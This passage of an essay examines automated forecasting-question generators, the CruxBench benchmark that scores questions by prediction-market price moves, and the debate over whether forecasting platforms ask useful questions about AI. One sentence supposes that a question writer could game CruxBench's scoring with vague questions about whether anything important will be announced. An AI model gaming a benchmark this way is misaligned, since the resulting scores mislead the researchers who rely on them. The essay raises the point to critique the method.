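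These checks would probably have caught the unmeasurable sanctions threshold and the exact casualty counts. The requirement that every question resolve by the end of 2025 would have ruled out questions that could be answered only after the war. The system might still have kept a question about a Security Council resolution that Russia was sure to veto, since it kept questions with near-certain answers.

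### How good the questions were

An expert forecaster researched the answers to 100 of the questions by hand and annulled three because they had no valid answer. Two of them relied on sources that did not publish the necessary data, and a US government shutdown stopped the data collection for the third. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% interval for their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample doesn't show that the system is better than Metaculus, but the system is probably not much worse.

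Expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions somewhat more harshly. They accepted 75%, rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The system also resolves its own questions. Three agents look for the answer, and if they disagree, a different model decides. This process got four of the 100 hand-checked questions wrong. The agents did worst when they had to search a database or establish that something obscure had not happened. For example, three agents gave the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because they took a lack of news reports as evidence that it had not done so. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so a person would need about 325 hours to resolve the whole set.

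Stronger models forecast the questions more accurately, as expected if the questions measure forecasting skill. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.207.

Bosse and colleagues also tried breaking questions into smaller ones. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, researched them and forecast their answers. Given these, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better in 94% of repeated samples. But the model also received the extra research done for the subquestions, most of it two days more recent than the original research. We can't tell how much the subquestions themselves helped without a comparison in which the model got the same amount of extra research on the main question.

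### Valid questions can still be uninformative

All of these tests concern validity, meaning whether a question has a clear answer and gives skilled forecasters an advantage. Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to decisions as secondary because it depends on who is deciding. That is reasonable for their purpose of comparing AI forecasters.

The results show that a valid question can still be uninformative. The set includes whether the Haas team would finish the 2025 Formula 1 season with at least 55 points, and whether the US government would project corn stocks of no more than 2.05 billion bushels. Both questions have clear answers, and research would help in forecasting them, but the answers would reveal little about AI. None of the twelve topics that the researchers found in the set was AI. The World Series question from the start could probably pass all four checks too.

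*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) adapts the system for AI policy by adding a test of relevance. The adapted system starts from research papers and similar material on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk. A language model scores each draft question from 0 to 100 on six qualities, which are weighted to give a total. These are importance, meaning whether the answer would change a policy or the use of resources (25%), how little research exists on the question (25%), how feasible it is to forecast (20%), and how soon, how suddenly and with how little warning the outcome would arrive (10% each). A run on six sources costs $15 to $30. For the largest source, a report on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, the process reduced 75 drafts to three.

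This is closer to what a funder or government needs, but adding the scores is a mistake. A draft with no importance could still get 75 points with perfect marks on everything else, and it needs only 60 to continue. Multiplying importance by the other scores would avoid this. The scores are also a language model's guesses, and no decision-maker has checked them. The questions resolve in late 2027, and their answers will show whether the forecasts were accurate but not whether the questions helped anyone decide.

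### Measuring informativeness with market prices

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to test whether language models can write informative questions. They use prediction markets as targets and ask a model for an indicator question. They then measure how far the market's price moves when the indicator resolves, so no person has to judge whether the question looks useful.

They started with all 108,101 markets on Polymarket on 25 March 2026 and kept 293 that had resolved yes or no. They left out markets about sports, cryptocurrency or weather, and those with little trading or almost no uncertainty. They also dropped a few markets about AI leaderboards, because the agent they used to resolve questions had trouble finding the data.

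For each target, the researchers picked a random period of up to 30 days, starting no earlier than September 2025 and ending at least three days before the target resolved. The model received up to ten news articles published before the period began. It had to write one yes-or-no question that would resolve within the period and was not just the target with an earlier deadline. Another model found the answer and when it became public. People who checked a sample agreed with its answer and date about 93% of the time.

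The researchers then compared the target's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after. They scored the change by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast has moved. The model's question scored zero if nobody could resolve it.

### Why only averages mean anything

An indicator resolves only one way, so a single score can be very misleading. If the 2% indicator from the earlier examples resolves yes, the target's probability rises from 10% to 60%, and the question scores 1.083 bits. If it resolves no, the target's probability barely changes, and the question scores 0.0009 bits. The question's true information value is 0.023 bits, about 26 times the score for no and about a fiftieth of the score for yes.

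Researchers can't calculate a question's true information value from one result, because they don't know how likely traders thought a yes was or where the price would have gone after the other answer. Across many questions, however, the dramatic answers should occur about as often as traders expect, so the average score approaches the average information value. Researchers can therefore use CruxBench to compare the models that write questions, but not to identify the best of their 293 questions.

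The averaging works only if prices don't drift in a predictable direction when indicators resolve. Dai and colleagues tested this on 2,088 indicators. For every starting price, the average later price was within about one percentage point of it.

### The scores

Dai and colleagues compared eight models with two reference scores. Random timing is the score for a moment chosen at random in the same period, which measures how much prices move anyway. The hindsight ceiling is the score for the moment with the largest move, which no question writer could reliably identify in advance. The table also gives the average fall in entropy, a second way to estimate the same quantity.

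| Writer of the indicators | Average divergence (bits) | Average fall in entropy (bits) | Questions that could be resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.011 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.009 | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 92.5% |
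| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 | 93.9% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.009 | – |
| Hindsight ceiling | 0.129 | 0.199 | – |

Only the first three models did significantly better than random timing on divergence, the main measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 bits above random timing, and its score was about an eighth of the hindsight ceiling.

The last column supports the distinction between validity and informativeness. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the eight models, wrote resolvable questions 93.9% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4, but its questions had the lowest average divergence.

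More capable models generally wrote more informative questions. The correlation between a model's divergence score and an index of general ability, which combines more than 50 tests, was 0.90, though the sample was only eight models.

The exact ranking is much less certain. The differences between the two columns measured in bits show how much noise remains. Ranking by the fall in entropy moves GPT-5.4 from third to sixth and GPT-3.5 Turbo from last to fourth, and no model significantly beats random timing on that measure. Divergence was the less noisy measure in 78 of 121 simulated settings, which is a reason to prefer it, but it is still noisy.

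### Whether the answers help other forecasters

Dai and colleagues also tested the questions without using price moves. They asked three other AI models to forecast each target, first from the news articles alone and then with one indicator and its answer added. Claude Opus 4.6's indicators improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Indicators from all eight models improved the score at least slightly, and those from models with higher divergence scores tended to help more (a correlation of 0.65).

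GPT-5.4's indicators were an exception, helping only modestly even though the model ranked third. The researchers read the indicators and found that many of the high-scoring ones were about public announcements and statements of intent, not concrete actions. An announcement can move a market even when it is weak evidence of the eventual outcome.

A simpler check is less encouraging. The indicators had resolved yes 32.4% of the time when the target eventually resolved yes and 29.5% of the time when it resolved no, a difference that could be due to chance. For the three strongest models the difference was 11 to 12 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant for any of them alone. This check probably understates the value of the questions, because a good indicator counts against the model if a yes on it makes a yes on the target less likely.

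### The Louvre jewels

Small differences in wording had large effects on the scores. When two models wrote questions with nearly the same meaning and both questions included a number, the numbers differed in 84% of pairs. In nearly a quarter of the pairs with similar meanings, the two questions resolved differently.

After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket ran a question on whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question on whether French police would identify or arrest at least one suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one on whether at least one suspect would be arrested and charged by 15 November.

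On 25 October, the French authorities announced two arrests, and the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's question resolved then and scored 0.135 bits. The formal charges came four days later, after traders had taken the arrests into account, so DeepSeek's question scored only 0.002 bits. Llama 3.1 8B's question was whether the police would recover any of the jewels by 15 November. They did not, and the market's probability barely moved when the deadline passed.

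Someone who wants an early warning should ask about the first event that would change the forecast, without adding conditions that delay the answer. But the low score doesn't show that DeepSeek's question was uninformative from the start, because someone who had heard no news since 21 October would have learned almost as much from "arrested and charged" as from "arrested". CruxBench measures what an answer adds to the information already in the market price, like the second term in the chain rule for sets of questions. An organiser choosing one question to forecast in advance may care more about the total information gained.

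### When prices move for other reasons

Attributing price moves to indicators is the weakest part of the method, and another of the researchers' examples shows why. The target question was whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, after a court ruling in a long contract dispute. On 12 November, news that the group would return raised the market's probability sharply.

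Llama 3.3 70B wrote a question about whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans for 2025. It resolved yes with the announcement and scored 0.502 bits, the same as GPT-5.4's much more specific question about talks to restart the group's activities. But a statement that the group would never perform again would also have resolved it yes. The market moved because of the announcement's content, which the answer alone would not have revealed. A writer could exploit this scoring with vague questions about whether anything important will be announced.

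CruxBench can also give an indicator too little credit. About 64% of the indicators resolved no because the event had not happened by the deadline. Traders notice the lack of news as the deadline approaches, so most of the price change may come before the question resolves. Suppose the even-odds indicator will resolve no, and the target's probability falls evenly from 10% to 5% over 30 days. The full change scores 0.024 bits, but the two days around the deadline would capture only about 0.00004 bits.

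Dai and colleagues' instructions also told the models that an ideal indicator would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together. The benchmark can't test this because a market price is a single number. The prompts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) start from disagreement. One asks a model to list four to eight subquestions on which the main question depends, then keep those that reasonable forecasters would answer differently. For each, the model must write two directly contradictory premises. A researcher could give a forecaster each premise in turn and see how far the forecast moves, instead of seeing the effect of only one answer.

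### Distant targets and newer models

The tested models are all older than the strongest available at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. More capable models tended to score higher, so newer models will probably write better questions. This is hard to confirm with CruxBench's present questions, because newer models may have learned the outcomes during training. Researchers would need to run the benchmark on targets that have not yet resolved.

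A more lasting limitation is that the targets are short-range market questions. No busy market has a price that shows how an event in 2030 would change the risk of human extinction by 2100. Someone has to supply conditional forecasts for such targets, as the superforecasters and experts did in the conditional trees study. At 20 minutes a question, a person would need about 4,700 hours to rate all 14,073 of Bosse and colleagues' drafts against one target. An AI forecaster could do it quickly and could also handle combinations of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person, but as Alexander notes, an AI would only need more computing.

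Conditional forecasts have been a weak point for AI. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested both about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think that AI is still behind the best superforecasters. One of their tests uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, so they can observe what happens both with and without the condition in a forecast.

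AI forecasters, like people, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that error would distort their choice of questions about AI. Suppose a breakthrough would raise the probability of a target from 5% to 45%. Asking about the breakthrough is worth 0.079 bits to a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance. A forecaster who gives it a 1% chance would value the same question at only 0.010 bits and might discard it.

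## The criticism that platforms ask what is easy to resolve

Software can now write and forecast questions by the thousand, but people still decide which ones appear on public platforms. Critics think they choose badly. Their criticism has three premises:

- Platforms favour questions that have clear answers, pay off soon and attract visitors.
- Questions chosen for these reasons have little bearing on strategic decisions about AI, such as whether a government should restrict a model or which safety research a funder should support.
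- The people and money involved would do more good on other questions.

Each premise could be true without the next. A platform might choose questions for their popularity and still get useful ones. A useless question does little harm if the people forecasting it would otherwise spend that time on leisure.

### Why quick, clear and popular questions win

Companies that run real-money markets have the strongest reasons to prefer quick, clear questions. A trader who loses money on a vague question will dispute the answer, so the rules have to leave very little to judgement. Long waits are also a problem because traders can't use their money elsewhere in the meantime.

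Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within ten years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays a dollar in ten years if the event does not happen is worth 0.97 / 1.04¹⁰ today, or about 66 cents. A contract that pays a dollar if it does happen is worth 2 cents. The two prices have to add up to a dollar, so the second contract could sell for anything from 2 to 34 cents, and no one would earn more by correcting the price than by investing elsewhere. If the same event had a 3% chance of happening within a month, the range would be only 3.0 to 3.3 cents. An exchange could narrow the ten-year range by paying interest on the money it holds. Short markets would still suit an exchange that charges a fee on each trade, since traders can bet the same money again next month.

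Many of the AI questions that attract money fit this description. Traders put about $1.95 million into Kalshi's and Polymarket's markets on the top AI model of November 2026, according to DeFi Rate, a site that tracks prediction markets. On 24 November, Google's price on Polymarket implied a 97.25% chance of winning, so there was little left to learn. Other versions cover the best model on a single day or the company in third place, as in Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, did not have the best model in the January market, but about a quarter of the trading that Accrue recorded in that market was on whether it would.

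Traders can also bet on AI policy, but they seem less interested in it than in which company has the best model. In mid-2026, Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January*, which also lists other markets, showed $1.97 million traded on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June and $132,000 on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would pass before 2027.

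Platforms that don't use real money rely on volunteers. Sempere points out that Metaculus's scoring rule encouraged people to forecast many questions, and that platforms pay forecasters badly or not at all. A volunteer with ten hours could answer 30 questions at 20 minutes each, or research one difficult question properly and earn far fewer points on the leaderboard. Tournament organisers also have to award prizes by a fixed date, so they can't base them on a question that stays open until 2040.

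Still, these platforms have more freedom than the exchanges in choosing questions. Metaculus lists a question on the highest score on an index of AI benchmarks, a number that is easy to look up. But it also sells tournaments and professional forecasting services, so some of its questions come from clients who have their own reasons for asking.

Manifold's users can ask about almost anything if they find someone to judge the answer. In *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, the question writer promised to accept the verdict of the Forbes columnist who made the prediction, even if the writer disagreed. *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* proposes a more strategic question. Someone would choose an approach to making AI safe, wait four years, ask respected researchers for advice, and then decide whether the approach had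 produced important results. A funder would want to know the answer, but traders would partly be forecasting the judge's opinion.

### What people trade on

Trading data from real-money markets supports the claim about popularity. Since July 2024, sports, politics and cryptocurrency have made up about 90% of trading on both Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Sports alone accounted for 80% on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket. A later *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week.

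The number of markets is similarly uneven across topics. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 357,359 Polymarket markets on sports and 243,242 on cryptocurrency, but only 20,330 on science. These totals exaggerate the imbalance, since an exchange can open a new market on the price of bitcoin every few minutes. They also don't show how many questions concern AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) groups technology launches with celebrity events and internet memes under "Other". That category holds 42.5% of the Polymarket markets in the study.

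*Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk, 2026) comes closest to counting AI questions. Its author, formerly Metaculus's chief technology officer, now runs FutureSearch, the company whose automated question writer appeared in the previous section. The author started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, removed subjects such as sports and cryptocurrency, and used FutureSearch's tools to sort the rest. Only 6,797 markets, or 3.5% of the original total, seemed potentially useful for monitoring risks, interpreting news, planning for new policies, checking leaders' claims or producing new information.

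A few dozen of the markets were about AI, with $25 million in trading, less than 0.4% of the money traded on markets the author considered useful. Only about a quarter of the markets in the sample lasted 90 days or more. Someone else might define "useful" differently, and the author's company sells AI forecasts that compete with these markets. But the definition would have to be much broader to change the overall picture.

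There seems to be no similar count for Metaculus or Manifold, or any count that sorts AI questions by both subject and date. The lack of counts matters because the best reply to the premise is that platforms differ. Platforms do sometimes ask serious questions. Metaculus accepted several from the conditional trees study, though relatively few people forecast them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include whether anyone will train an AI model with at least 10²⁷ computational operations before June 2027, and whether the US drug regulator would authorise a medical device that uses a language model by 31 March 2026. The evidence for the premise is strong for real-money exchanges and much weaker for the other platforms, where the volunteers' own preferences may matter at least as much as the organisers' choices.

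### Whether popular questions bear on strategy

Even a question chosen for its popularity could help with strategy. McCaslin and colleagues compared the subjects of all 75 interview questions with those of all 265 platform questions. A question could have more than one subject label, so they report each subject as a share of all labels. The table also shows the share of questions with each label, calculated from their counts.

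| Subject | Platforms, share of labels | Interviews, share of labels | Platforms, share of questions | Interviews, share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 48% | 36% | 72% | 59% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 33% | 24% | 49% | 39% |
| Alignment | 12% | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| Harms from AI | 7% | 20% | 10% | 33% |

A third of the interview questions were about harms, compared with a tenth of the platform questions. A team member also checked whether the platforms already covered the experts' ideas on alignment. Of 31 ideas, two were wholly or mostly covered, 12 were partly covered, and 17 were mostly or entirely missing. The biggest gaps were questions about AI systems seeking power and about what developers think of alignment work. But only one person rated the coverage, and the team had an interest in showing that its questions were new.

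The subjects differ partly because the interviewers asked worried experts to name signs of human extinction from AI, so many answers were about harm. Experts on employment or military strategy would have produced a different list. A question's subject also doesn't show how informative it is. Revenue from deep learning belongs under capabilities and investment, yet the superforecasters found it more informative about extinction than most of the questions about harm. The ninefold difference in information value is better evidence for the critics, although it also depends on using extinction as the target and came after some screening.

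The sample also left out every question due to resolve before 2027, so it can't be used to test the criticism about short-range questions. Including them would have added questions like the leaderboard contests, but also ones about laws and company decisions expected within a year or two, so the gap might have been wider or narrower.

The questions that Sempere criticised in Metaculus's AI progress tournament looked years ahead. One covered the number of language-processing papers from January 2021 to January 2030, and another covered software's share of the American economy in the last quarter of 2030. These questions are easy to resolve when the time comes, but Sempere complained that they had little connection to any decision. A longer deadline would not fix that.

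Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus worked with the AI Index, a Stanford University project that tracks AI progress, on an earlier tournament that instead focused on questions policymakers were expected to value. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), the organisers collected 100 such questions through structured interviews. Forecasters made 2,700 predictions, an average of 27 per question. On the questions that had resolved by then, the community's average Brier score was 0.146, better than the 0.25 it would have earned by always predicting 50%.

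This is a good counter-example to the claim that platforms only ask what is easy to resolve. It also shows that organisers were interviewing people to develop questions on AI more than three years before the conditional trees study. But Mishra and colleagues don't report whether any policymaker used the forecasts. "Expected to be valuable" was the organisers' judgement, and accurate forecasts don't show that it was right.

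The preference for easily checked answers may also distort people's view of AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Questions about AI's abilities usually need a verifiable task, such as a maths problem or a coding test, because otherwise nobody can agree on the answer. Suppose half of a job consists of verifiable tasks, of which AI can do 90%, and the other half of open-ended tasks, of which it can do 30%. AI can then do 60% of the job, but someone who follows only easily checked questions would think it could do 90%.

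Organisers can avoid this error and still ask questions with clear answers. Revenue is easy to look up, and it reflects open-ended work as well as verifiable work because customers pay for help with both. Surveys such as LEAP include questions about how much people use AI at work. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, which is a reason to ask about adoption as well as test scores.

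A question with a more relevant definition often takes more work to resolve, though. Polymarket's traders find the leading AI company by looking at a leaderboard. Sempere's group defined a leading laboratory as one that had carried out, within the past two years, a training run at least a hundredth as large as the biggest so far. That definition is more informative about who could build the most powerful systems, but applying it requires good records of training runs, which may not exist. Sempere also mentions a CSET method that combines several overlapping questions into an index, so that the answer doesn't depend on a single imperfect definition. This takes more work, and forecasters may find a set of nearly identical questions dull.

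Real-money AI markets currently seem to offer little to a person choosing a model, a company choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation, as an article in Asterisk argues. Kalshi's market on the week's best AI models, for example, covers too short a period to help with any of these decisions. But some easily resolved questions could be useful. A government that regulates models by the computation used to train them could act on a forecast of when a model's training will first exceed 10²⁷ operations.

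### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

The argument that forecasting diverts people from better work is older than the recent boom in prediction markets. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would substantially change its estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Emrik (2022), in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, objected that the prizes could draw researchers away from making AI safe. Emrik argued that someone could forecast everything about AI perfectly without making it any safer, while researchers working on solutions learn a lot about the prospects as they go.

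The forecaster Misha Yagudin replied that the information could be very valuable to this funder, which might move almost all its money to AI if it concluded that the danger was high enough. Sempere added that forecasts of nuclear risk had already affected some decisions. Within a day, Emrik had partly backed down, agreeing that the details of each case would usually matter more than the general argument. The remaining argument was that more forecasting is wasteful if no likely result would change what people work on, which is close to the test of decision value.

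Marcus Abramovitch revived the dispute with a much stronger claim in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. The piece addresses effective altruists, who try to use money and time to do the most good. Abramovitch estimates that they have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and thinks that is enough for clear results to have appeared. Abramovitch compares forecasting with other causes they support, which have gotten hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saved about 200,000 lives through malaria charities, and finds no comparable case of forecasts leading to demonstrably better decisions.

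Abramovitch's explanation is that supporters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve. Forecasting is also fun, and people can feel productive while moving a market from 57% to 53%. If forecasts were so useful, buyers would pay teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and software.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute and a co-author of both of its studies of informative questions, replied under the post. Rosenberg shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but said much of the impact was confidential. The Institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. It had also done commissioned work to guide grants by Coefficient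 Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

The public evidence is mostly citations. Rosenberg mentions the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports and several newspapers. These citations show that people found the forecasts worth quoting, but not that anyone made a better decision because of them.

Rosenberg's best public example is a call for proposals in which Coefficient Giving offered funding for better AI benchmarks and cited the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Rosenberg says the Institute was told that these findings played a part in the funding decision. The case also gives the critics some support, because the useful finding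 was that a popular and easily scored kind of question was uninformative. It's still not known how much Coefficient Giving would have done without the tournament, or how much good the new benchmarks have done.

The replies to Rosenberg were mixed. Abramovitch warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. Another reader thought Rosenberg's defence depended mostly on AI, so funders should compare the Institute with other AI safety projects, which set a higher standard. Rosenberg agreed with the comparison, since most of the Institute's funding goes to work on AI, and argued that measuring AI is worth doing alongside safety research and policy work. Rosenberg also said the Institute shows its confidential cases to its funders and lets them judge. That is reasonable for the funders but doesn't help anyone else settle the dispute.

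Another objection was that forecasts might influence decisions in harmful ways. One critic called AI companies' safety policies weak and thought superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made those policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the Institute's work with companies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree. The objection still applies to claims of impact in general, because a forecast can make a decision worse.

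Rosenberg also concedes a lot to the critics of platforms, saying that prediction markets have no good way to collect forecasts of a policy's effects, give poor incentives for long-range and low-probability forecasts, and discourage people from sharing their reasoning. Ordinary platforms also rarely get forecasts from experts policymakers trust. The Institute therefore pays people directly to answer the questions it wants answered. Rosenberg is mainly defending commissioned research, so someone could accept the whole defence and still want to stop funding platforms.

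A representative of the Swift Centre corrected Abramovitch's claim that it had received millions in grants, and said most of its income came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. It had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team. Abramovitch had argued that such customers would be a sign of real value, but outsiders can't see whether the advice was good.

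One commenter reported that Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund after it granted $15.9 million in 2025, though other programmes can still pay for forecasting. Forecasts would repay the $15.9 million if they led funders to move about $32 million a year to projects that do 50% more good per dollar. Rosenberg notes that governments and charities are spending many billions on AI policy, and $32 million is about 3% of one billion. The spending could plausibly be worthwhile, but the public record doesn't show that forecasts have moved anything like that amount.

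### What easy questions are good for

Some defenders accept that many questions are trivial but think they give people practice and help organisers find out who forecasts well. Abramovitch sees no evidence that trivial markets do either. Organisers do need many questions that resolve soon to rank forecasters, so that skill outweighs luck. But a ranking based on sports or bitcoin prices may be a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI developments. Organisers can get the same benefit from questions about AI that resolve within a year.

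In annual surveys of AI forecasts, hundreds of people predict AI companies' revenue, benchmark scores and other indicators a year ahead. During the 2026 dispute, an organiser defended the surveys as a way to show everyone how fast AI was moving compared with expectations and to find out whose predictions were most accurate, and said they were not meant to produce forecasts for important decisions. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The organiser thought some readers were making too much of individual rankings based on so few questions, and called the decision to run the 2026 survey borderline, although the work took at most about 80 hours.

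Public forecasts can also create common knowledge, where everyone knows a number and knows that others know it too. One participant in the dispute recalled that in 2016 prominent news outlets put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the American presidency at about 99%, and credited prediction markets with the more sensible odds that such outlets publish now. The Asterisk article also suggests that widely reported markets may influence an organisation more than a private conversation with a chatbot, because many decisions depend on what everyone else believes. This is a good reason to publish forecasts on AI, but it is strongest when the subject is important, since common knowledge of this week's leaderboard favourite has very little value.

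Another hope is that entertaining questions will attract traders who then move on to useful ones. Google tried this with its internal prediction market in 2005. Traders haven't clearly made that move on the big exchanges. The two exchanges' combined monthly trading rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to roughly $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center. But monthly trading on the markets judged useful in an Asterisk article was about $466 million in early 2026, below its peak of $534 million around the 2024 American election. The typical useful market had also shrunk, from $81,000 to $42,000.

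These figures weaken both the claim that the effort would do more good elsewhere and the hope that it will spread. People who bet on basketball are unlikely to start forecasting AI policy because a charity asks them to. Funders can realistically redirect only their own money, question writers' time, and perhaps some of the forecasters who already care about AI.

### Who supplies the questions

Platforms can't ask the questions decision-makers need answered unless someone tells them what those questions are. During the dispute, one reader wondered whose job it was to tell them, and how much time charity leaders spent trying to think of forecasts that would affect their work. If the leaders had tried hard and found none, that would be evidence for Abramovitch's view, but if they had never tried, there might be useful questions nobody had asked.

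Organisers have sometimes asked serious questions and found no one to use the answers. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. According to an article in Asterisk, these markets attracted only about $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. One market gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, and a week later the Omicron variant arrived and cases exceeded it. Metaculus has asked what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Decision-makers should find such questions more useful than most, but the questions haven't become popular with them either.

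People who bring their own questions may not get enough forecasts. One Metaculus user said that they asked mostly about things they wanted to know, but usually got so few forecasts that they tended not to change their mind. The user suggested paying forecasters to work on important questions. Others noted that even five or ten forecasts from suitable people can be much better than one, so a client with a specific decision doesn't need a large crowd.

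The process of writing a question may also be useful. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw accurate forecasts as something of a by-product and valued having to find useful questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into steps. The staff member doubted that any important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, so paying for slightly better accuracy seemed less worthwhile than helping institutions do this work themselves.

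AI forecasters could make it easier for decision-makers to ask their own questions. Rosenberg expects policy researchers to be able to give an AI forecaster confidential documents and ask about the exact choice they face. Decision-makers have told the Institute that being able to use confidential documents is especially important. An official couldn't ask such a question on a public platform, because publishing it might reveal the policy under consideration. Another participant wanted funders to move their money from platforms and tournaments to automated forecasting, better questions and help with using the answers. Question writers would then have to spend more time with officials to find out what the officials might do differently in response to a forecast.
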